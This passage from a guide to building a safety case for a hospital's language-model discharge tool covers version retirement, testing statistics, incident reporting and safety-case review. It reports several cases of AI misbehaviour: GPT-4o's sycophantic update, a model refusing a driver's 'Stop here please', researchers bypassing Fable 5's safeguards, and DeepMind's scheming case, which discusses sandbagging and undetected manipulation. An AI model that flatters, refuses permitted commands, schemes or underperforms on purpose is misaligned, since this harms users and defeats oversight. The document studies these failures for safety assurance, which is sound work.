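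This was probably an improvement for most users. But a hospital that tested a Fable 5-based tool in July might have been testing the substitute model much of the time. The supplier should therefore log both the model requested and the model used for each request.

### How long a hospital can keep the version it tested

Many developers let customers request an exact version of a model, often identified by its date, instead of whichever is newest. The supplier of the discharge tool should do this, and should keep numbered versions of its own instructions and filters. The arrangement lasts only until the developer retires the model. In early December 2026, the rules published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, were:

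| Company | Notice or retirement date | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | Shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons; some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after shutdown |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Some cloud partners set their own dates |
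| Microsoft, government cloud | Retirement date 18 months after launch, with at least 60 days' notice | Some customers move to a replacement automatically |
| Google Cloud | Stable versions usually have a retirement date from the start | No new access in the last month |

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about a year old, and it did so on 30 November, which is short notice for a hospital. A hospital that had spent six months testing a tool built on that model could have used the tool for at most eight months.

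Companies can also give less notice than their published periods. OpenAI gave customers three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, although its policy is to give six months for generally available models. Microsoft can shorten the notice period if it finds a security or compliance problem with a model. The hospital's contract with the supplier should specify a notice period and provide access to both the old and new versions during that time. The supplier can promise only what it has obtained from the developer.

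The hospital should also check what happens when its model version is retired. Varshney (2026), answering a customer's question on Microsoft's support site, explains that a deployment can either move automatically to the latest default version or stay on a fixed version until that version is retired. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved some government cloud customers from a version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. An automatic change is convenient for an office assistant, but for the discharge tool it could be worse than an outage, because nurses would notice an outage but might not notice a change of model.

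When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of that model. From 6 January 2027, its existing self-serve customers will no longer be able to create new fine-tuned models, so a hospital that had fine-tuned a model through OpenAI would need another way to adapt the replacement model.

The supplier could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else could change or withdraw it. But the supplier would then have to find and fix the model's faults without help from a developer that monitors millions of other users.

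### A standing set of test records

Software engineers use regression tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The discharge tool's regression set might contain 500 patient records, including every record where the tool has made a serious error, several for each known hazard, and some ordinary ones. Code could check the drug lists and doses within minutes, while pharmacists read the explanations, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each.

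The hospital should decide beforehand what blocks a change. A sensible rule would be to block it for even one dangerous error on a record the old version handled reliably. Because a model's answers vary, the testers should run the riskiest records several times with each version.

This set cannot provide an overall error rate, since the hospital chose many of the records because they were difficult. It also needs new records as doctors start prescribing new drugs. The hospital should keep its own copy of the records and the expected answers, because testing services can be shut down too. OpenAI scheduled its testing service for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

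### Comparing 6 errors with 12

The hospital also needs a larger random sample for a new model version. Suppose pharmacists grade 3,000 drafts from each version and find serious errors in 6 from the old version and 12 from the new. Over 200,000 discharges a year, those rates would produce 400 and 800 drafts with serious errors.

The new version may make twice as many errors as the old one, but the test is too small to show that. If the two versions were equally good, so that each of the 18 errors was equally likely to come from either, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur about 24% of the time. The results are compatible with the new version making anywhere from about 30% fewer errors than the old one to more than six times as many.

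Reporting "no significant difference" and switching would be a more dangerous mistake. The test has not shown that the new version is as good as the old one, and the hospital needs evidence that it is safe enough. Suppose the hospital had decided to accept a version only if it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 draft in 250 (0.4%) contained a serious error. The upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 0.39% for the old version, which just passes. It is about 0.65% for the new one, so the hospital can reject the new version without proving that it is worse.

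It can learn more if both versions drafted instructions for the same 3,000 patients. Records on which both failed reveal nothing about which is better, so the comparison depends on those where only one did. The same totals can then be weak or fairly strong evidence:

| Both versions failed | Only the old failed | Only the new failed | Chance of so uneven a split if they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
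| 0 records | 6 | 12 | 24% |
| 3 records | 3 | 9 | 15% |
| 5 records | 1 | 7 | 7% |
| 6 records | 0 | 6 | 3% |

In the last case, the new version made every error the old one did and six more. The hospital could run those six records 20 times with each version to see whether the new errors recur. This would help explain the errors, but not estimate how common they are on the wards.

A larger test would give a clearer answer, but it would take much more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%, the hospital would need about 12,000 drafts from each version if it used different patients for each. Grading them would take 1,200 hours, which would occupy nearly four pharmacists full time throughout a 60-day notice period.

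Meanwhile, the hospital should stay on the old version and read the 12 errors. If nine of them concern taking tablets with food, the supplier could replace the model's wording on that subject with a pharmacist's, then test the revised tool on new records. Even if the old version is about to be retired, the hospital should not accept the failed version for general use. It could try the new version for patients on a few low-risk medicines, with a pharmacist checking every sheet, and use the standard form for everyone else.

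### How GPT-4o's flattery passed the tests

Comparisons like this detect only the faults that graders look for. For example, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it flatter ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

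OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and measures how they respond. None of the tests required for release measured this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

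OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Afterwards, the company started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B test results were good, and to giving more weight to expert testers' doubts. It had not announced this update in advance, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

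The hospital could make a similar mistake by asking nurses which version they preferred. They might well choose the one that wrote warmer, more reassuring sheets, even if it told patients on blood thinners not to worry about bruises. If an experienced pharmacist feels uneasy about a new version but cannot yet say why, the hospital should delay it, because waiting does little harm while the old version still works.

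### Checking drafts after the switch

A new model version can also cause problems that ordinary system checks miss. News.baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's advice on replacing models, warns that a replacement can make summaries longer and more hedged without causing crashes or raising error rates. A longer discharge sheet may be harder for a patient to follow even if it contains no errors.

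Some warning signs are easy to measure on every draft, such as its length, how much nurses edit it and whether the filter rejects it. If the filter normally rejects 2% of drafts, or 11 a day, and suddenly rejects 33 in a day, the supplier should investigate that day. A fall to zero would also be suspicious, because the filter might have stopped working.

Pharmacists still have to read a random sample, because a discharge sheet, unlike a loan, has no later outcome that reliably shows whether it was right. Checking 150 drafts a day for the first 20 days after a switch would take one pharmacist about seven and a half hours a day. The pharmacist would find an average of 6 serious errors over the 20 days at the old error rate, and 12 if the rate had doubled.

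The hospital then has to choose how many errors will make it stop using the new version. If it stops at 12, it will almost never stop a version that is as good as the old one, but it will miss a doubling of the error rate nearly half the time. If it stops at 10, it will catch a doubling about three times in four, but it will have an 8% chance of stopping a good version. The lower threshold is better here because a false alarm only means that nurses go back to the standard form for a while. The hospital should also stop using the tool after any error that seriously injures a patient, regardless of the count.

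### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026

A model can also become unavailable without notice. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, got a normal reply at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59.

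The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws. The company still added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on its own platforms the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of other cloud platforms waited slightly longer.

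Few hospitals would have relied on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But the order was unrelated to medicine, and a similar one could affect a model that a hospital had used safely for a year. If the discharge tool were unavailable for the same 19 days, more than 10,000 patients would need their instructions written another way.

The error message Willison received recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A tool that switched to it automatically would have kept running on a model the hospital might never have tested. The pharmacy's standard form is a safer fallback if staff still use it regularly and the pharmacy has enough people to handle the extra work. The hospital could check this by switching off the tool on one ward for a day. It could also keep a second model ready, preferably from another developer, but would have to test that model as thoroughly as the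 main one.

Neither the hospital nor its supplier can easily judge how likely another such order is. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. The administration has since drawn up a framework for advanced models but has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear which models the framework covers.

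### Telling other users about an error

In aviation, an airline that discovers a dangerous fault can help protect passengers on other airlines. Operators and manufacturers must report certain events to the regulator, which can issue an airworthiness directive requiring every operator of the affected aircraft model to inspect or repair it. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system for pilots, mechanics and controllers to report their mistakes. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report to NASA within ten days.

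A warning helps only if it identifies the real problem. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the regulator ordered operators to add emergency instructions to the flight manual, but the order did not mention MCAS. A second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

General-purpose models have no comparable system in 2026. US state laws on incident reporting mainly cover catastrophes. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but this does not entitle a hospital using the model to be told about them. The AI Incident Database, a voluntary public collection, relies heavily on news reports, so it is likely to miss incidents the press doesn't cover, such as a wrong dose.

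Medical device reporting comes closer. If the discharge tool counted as a device in the United States, the hospital would have to send the FDA and the manufacturer a report of any death the tool may have caused. The FDA publishes these reports in a searchable database, but organises them by device. If two companies sold different tools built on the same model, and both confused the same pair of drugs, perhaps nobody would connect the reports.

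Developers have made more progress on security. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their draft would score how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These measures don't cover ordinary errors, such as a model giving wrong information about a blood thinner.

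Until something better exists, the hospital can require its supplier by contract to report serious errors to the developer and warn other customers. Each report should include the draft, the relevant part of the record without the patient's name, the exact versions of the model, instructions and filter, and whether the nurse caught the error. Hospitals that use the same tool could also pool their reports. An error that occurs once in 100,000 drafts would appear about twice a year at this hospital group, and staff could easily mistake it for bad luck. Ten similar groups would together see about 20 a year, which might be enough for someone to notice a pattern, such as most of the errors involving the same drug.

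## Writing the safety case and judging it

By this point, the hospital group has an intended-use statement, a list of hazards, test results and a plan for handling changes. Different people probably wrote them and keep them separately. A safety case combines them into one argument that an outsider can follow and challenge.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous error". Evidence is a record that people have reason to trust, such as the pharmacists' grades for 3,000 drafts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It is easy to leave out because the connection seems obvious to whoever ran the test. Here, the writers would have to argue that the hospital chose the records at random, that each came from a different patient, and that the wards now use the same version of the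 system that wrote the graded drafts. If any of these is false, finding no dangerous errors in 3,000 drafts is much weaker evidence for the claim.

The writers also state the assumptions they make without proof and the context, which is the use, place and version that the claims cover. One assumption for the discharge tool is that the medication list is correct when the pharmacist confirms it. Engineers often draw the whole case as a diagram of boxes and arrows in Goal Structuring Notation.

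Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). British offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. NCC Group (2026) links the method's development to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Lawmakers had struggled to keep up with new technologies, so the Act set safety as a goal and left firms to justify how they met it. The same approach is attractive for general-purpose models, which change faster than regulators can write detailed rules.

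A checklist takes less work, and a good one stops people forgetting a step. But a hospital can tick "tested on local patients" whether it tested 30 records or 3,000. In a safety case, the hospital would have to explain what the test was meant to prove, and a reviewer could object that 30 records cannot prove it. Nobody has shown conclusively that this extra work prevents accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that industries adopted them because they looked sensible.

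### The BIG argument

Habli's group at the University of York designed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument as a template for AI safety cases. Writers balance safety against other values such as fairness and privacy, integrate the social and technical evidence into one traceable chain, and ground the case in established safety engineering. The template's four linked arguments run from the broadest question to the most technical.

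The ethical argument is about whether anyone should deploy the system at all. The writers have to show that its benefits, its remaining risks and its limits on people's freedom to decide for themselves are distributed fairly among everyone affected. No group should bear the risk without any of the benefit. For the discharge tool, the hospital would have to justify excluding patients who need a translated sheet, since they would gain nothing from the tool.

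The system argument covers the tool in its workplace. The writers define the operating context, identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them, and show that the system stays safe both within that context and when something pushes it outside. The context has to include what staff really do. Habli and colleagues give the example of intensive care nurses, who are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may ask them to give the drug first and let the doctor write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription would block this practice, which helps patients. The discharge tool waits for a pharmacist's confirmation, so it could cause a similar problem on a Sunday evening.

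An argument about the model's specific purpose then traces each safety requirement into the data, training and tests. The York researchers illustrate this with a model that recommends sepsis treatment, including drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in the dose of these drugs can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers gave the model information about the change in dose and penalised large jumps during training, which cut the figure to 8%.

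A hospital that rents a closed language model cannot retrain it in this way. It also depends on the developer for much of the remaining argument, which covers general-purpose models. For each dangerous ability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls keep the risk low enough. This part of the argument also covers behaviour that would be worrying in any use, such as hiding abilities during tests.

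The template is useful because it makes writers connect a hazard on the ward to a test in the developer's laboratory. It does not determine how much evidence is enough, and Habli and colleagues say the field urgently needs worked examples from real AI systems.

### What a deployer can show about a closed model

*What's Your Context*, by Feakins and colleagues, extended the BIG argument to organisations that build on closed models. A follow-up, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), tried a safety argument on software for cars. It used Talk2Drive, an open-source program in which a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words and a language model chooses a command for the vehicle. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models in a test setting.

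When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Developers train models to refuse some requests as a safety measure, but this refusal created a hazard. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and the slowest took up to 105 seconds. The models are old and the test was tiny, so the results do not show how often such failures would happen today. The researchers used the results only to show that the failures were possible.

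Their safety argument also divides the work between the model's developer and the carmaker. Only the developer controls the model's training. The carmaker has to show that it chose a suitable model, tested it in the vehicle and added effective safeguards. The researchers marked branches of the diagram as incomplete where they lacked adequate evidence, for example on how a safety monitor for the language model would operate. They also noted that telling a model in plain text how to behave, a common safeguard, remains untested in safety-critical settings.

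*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* raises the question of which general claims about a model would be most useful to the firms that build on it. A useful claim for the hospital would be that a dated version of the model copied ten-item lists without omissions in a stated number of trials, using a test that others can repeat.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

AI developers have begun to write their own safety cases, mostly about catastrophic dangers that do not depend on a particular customer. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

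DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. The company tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it lacked them. This is called an inability argument. It is attractive because the developer does not have to prove that the model's goals are good if the model cannot scheme successfully.

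In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published an outside assessment. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and the company's decision to publish them, but found much of the groundwork missing:

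- **The system.** The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- **The setting.** DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- **The harm.** The case had no definition of "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own, which included losses above $1 billion.
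- **The hazards.** DeepMind described three kinds of sabotage in prose but published no hazard log with causes, severity ratings and an argument that the list was complete.
- **The limits of validity.** DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would end it sooner. Meanwhile, developers try to improve many of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on, such as planning.

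The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary checks let a bad change through without anyone hiding it. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeded it. The CrowdStrike failure is a good counterexample to the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram that the model could not cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim in the text about scheming, because it was an accident rather than sabotage.

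Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The model might also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind had not ruled this out.

Some of the criticism is less serious. The reviewers objected that the safety case departed from a format that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. They also held it to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. A research paper does not need a hazard log, but the document should make clear whether it is research or the basis for a deployment decision.

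### Starting the argument before the model exists

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" for what is usually a justification of a finished model, based mainly on tests that revealed nothing dangerous. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

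Under this proposal, a developer would start its safety case before training and continue it until the model is retired. The sample argument covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer would show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, it might first limit what the model learns about them, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and finally add safeguards for requests that still succeed. A named person would accept the remaining risk.

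Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a record of careful decisions supports weaker conclusions about a model than about an engine. The record is still worth having, because a reviewer who sees only the final test results cannot tell whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or merely failed to find it.

The hospital can follow the same advice by starting its safety case before it buys the tool. If it waits until it has signed the contract and trained the nurses, everyone involved will want to conclude that the tool is safe.

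### A short case for the discharge tool

Suppose the hospital group has done the work described in the earlier sections. Its top claim might be:

*Used as the intended-use statement allows, the tool will let no more than 40 dangerous medication sheets a year reach patients, which is fewer than the present method does.*

The context is adults on the general medical and surgical wards, one dated version of the model, and six months. The writers assume that the pharmacist's list is right and that nurses will have as much time to check drafts as they had in the simulation.

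The figure of 40 comes from multiplying the limits from the hospital's two tests: at most 200 dangerous drafts a year, of which nurses probably miss no more than one in five. For comparison, suppose pharmacists also graded 1,500 of the hospital's present sheets and found 3 dangerous ones. That would suggest about 400 a year, though with only 3 found, the true number could be as low as 80.

Four sub-claims support the top claim:

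| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows the main ways the tool could harm a patient | The hazard analysis and a list of past errors on discharge sheets | Nurses, doctors and pharmacists took part, and a separate team found no further serious hazard |
| Safeguards control those hazards | Tests of the dose-copying code, the blocked wards and the cancelled drafts; the simulated ward | Every hazard has at least one safeguard that does not rely on the language model |
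| The finished tool rarely makes a dangerous error | The 3,000 graded drafts | The records came from randomly chosen patients, and the supplier had never seen them |
| Staff will notice if the tool gets worse, and can stop using it | Version logs, the standing test records and a day with the tool switched off | The hospital set the stopping rule in advance, and the ward managed with the standard form |

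Two gaps stay open because the developer discloses too little.

Other customers may have reported wrong advice about medicines, but the developer gives the supplier only a general warning that the model can make mistakes. An error that occurs once in 20,000 drafts would affect about ten drafts a year, and the 3,000-draft test had only about a one-in-seven chance of including it. If the developer knew that the error involved one particular drug and said so, the hospital could test that drug directly.

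**Unannounced changes.** The developer keeps the dated version available but does not promise to report changes to its own filters. The hospital therefore cannot show that the system its nurses use in April is the one it tested in March. Running the standing test records every week would probably reveal a large change but could miss a small one.

For each gap, the writers should record what could go wrong, what the hospital is doing about it in the meantime, and who has accepted the remaining risk. For the unknown faults, a pharmacist might check every sheet that includes insulin or a blood thinner, and the medical director might sign to accept the remaining risk.

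### How a reviewer would judge it

A safety engineer and a pharmacist from another hospital could review the case well together. They should read the hazard analysis first. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure to verify a system against its requirements. The failures arose earlier, from requirements that did not address a hazard.

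The reviewers might next ask how many errors the grading pharmacists miss. If the pharmacists catch only 80%, the limit rises from 40 to 50, but the comparison with the present method still holds because the same correction applies to the old sheets.

The nurses' catch rate is a bigger problem, because the nurses on the simulated ward knew they were being watched. If nurses on a busy ward did no better than the physicians in Biro's simulation, up to 133 dangerous sheets a year could reach patients. The present method might produce as few as 80, so the hospital could no longer claim an improvement.

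On this evidence, the reviewers should reject the top claim for the whole hospital group. They could reasonably support a three-month trial with patients on a few low-risk medicines, with a pharmacist checking every sheet after the nurse. The trial would measure how many errors nurses miss in ordinary work, which is the most important figure missing from the safety case.

The same questions would serve for an airline or a bank:

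1. What decision will people make on the basis of this case, and who will make it?
2. Exactly which model version, instructions, tools, safeguards and users does it cover?
3. How did the writers decide how much harm is acceptable?
4. Did the people who will use the system help to look for hazards, and can the reviewer think of one they missed?
5. Does each piece of evidence support the claim as worded, or only a narrower one?
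6. Which assumption would do the most damage if it were false?
7. What does the developer know that the writers do not?
8. What date or change would end the case's validity?
9. Which doubts remain, and who accepted them?

### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case that had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

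*The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that competent work on the Nimrod's safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech by the judge who led the inquiry, describes what went wrong. The manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base, few of whom knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. The case left 40% of the risks open or without proper controls, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

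Haddon-Cave also listed the faults of military safety cases in general, adding some that the safety researcher Tim Kelly had identified. Several would be easy to recognise in a hospital's case:

- Consultants wrote it without visiting the wards.
- It is so long that no nurse has read it.
- A confusing font gets as much space as a fatal overdose.
- It reports that staff have dealt with every hazard, but the hazard log contains open entries.
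- The auditor checked that the documents existed and never watched anyone use the tool.
- Nobody has opened it since the day of approval.

Another possible fault in a safety case for a general-purpose model is citing the developer's test scores without explaining how they relate to the task.

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports this conclusion. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change that attitude, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected the idea. A new name would probably not have helped much. More practically, he recommended that organisations write their own cases, keep them short, and give the people who use and maintain the equipment a major part in the work. He still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly.

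Independent challenge is the most direct remedy for wishful arguing. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. They also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. One used DeepMind's own results to argue that human oversight of AI is weaker than the company assumed. In one test, models had swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. Challenge works only if the reviewers have the standing to stop a project, which JPMorgan's model reviewers lacked in 2012.

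As they work, writers can also record what engineers call defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby built their method, Assurance 2.0, around finding and resolving them. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Writers must either answer each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is small enough for a responsible person to accept.

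The hospital's case for all its wards would fail this standard, because there is credible doubt about the nurses' real catch rate, and that doubt could reverse the conclusion. A narrower case for the three-month trial might pass. One strength of the method is that it pushes the hospital towards a claim it can support, but it takes skill and time. Barrett's team also tried weighing the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation, and found the exercise instructive but its outputs not directly useful.

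More rigour can bring back excessive paperwork. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a hazard log, system diagrams, risk targets, full details of every test and much else, which could make the safety case very long. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, thought a safety case need only identify the methods used and where to find the details. Under this sensible compromise, the discharge tool's case could fit on four pages, provided that a reviewer could open the 3,000 graded drafts that support it.

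### Independent audit of developers in 2026

Outsiders have begun to check developers' safety arguments, though mostly by invitation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, for a pilot report in 2025 and for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed a safety case with far less help from its developer, call METR's work the closest to their own. A single round of comments took them about four months of one person's time, which is long for a company that releases a new model every few months. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028.

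These reviews concern sabotage and other severe dangers, so they do little to support a hospital's claims about discharge sheets. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators could share their knowledge with industry regulators. An auditor could do something similar for the hospital. With access to the developer's confidential fault reports, the auditor could tell the hospital whether other customers had found errors in medication advice, and for which drugs, without naming those customers.
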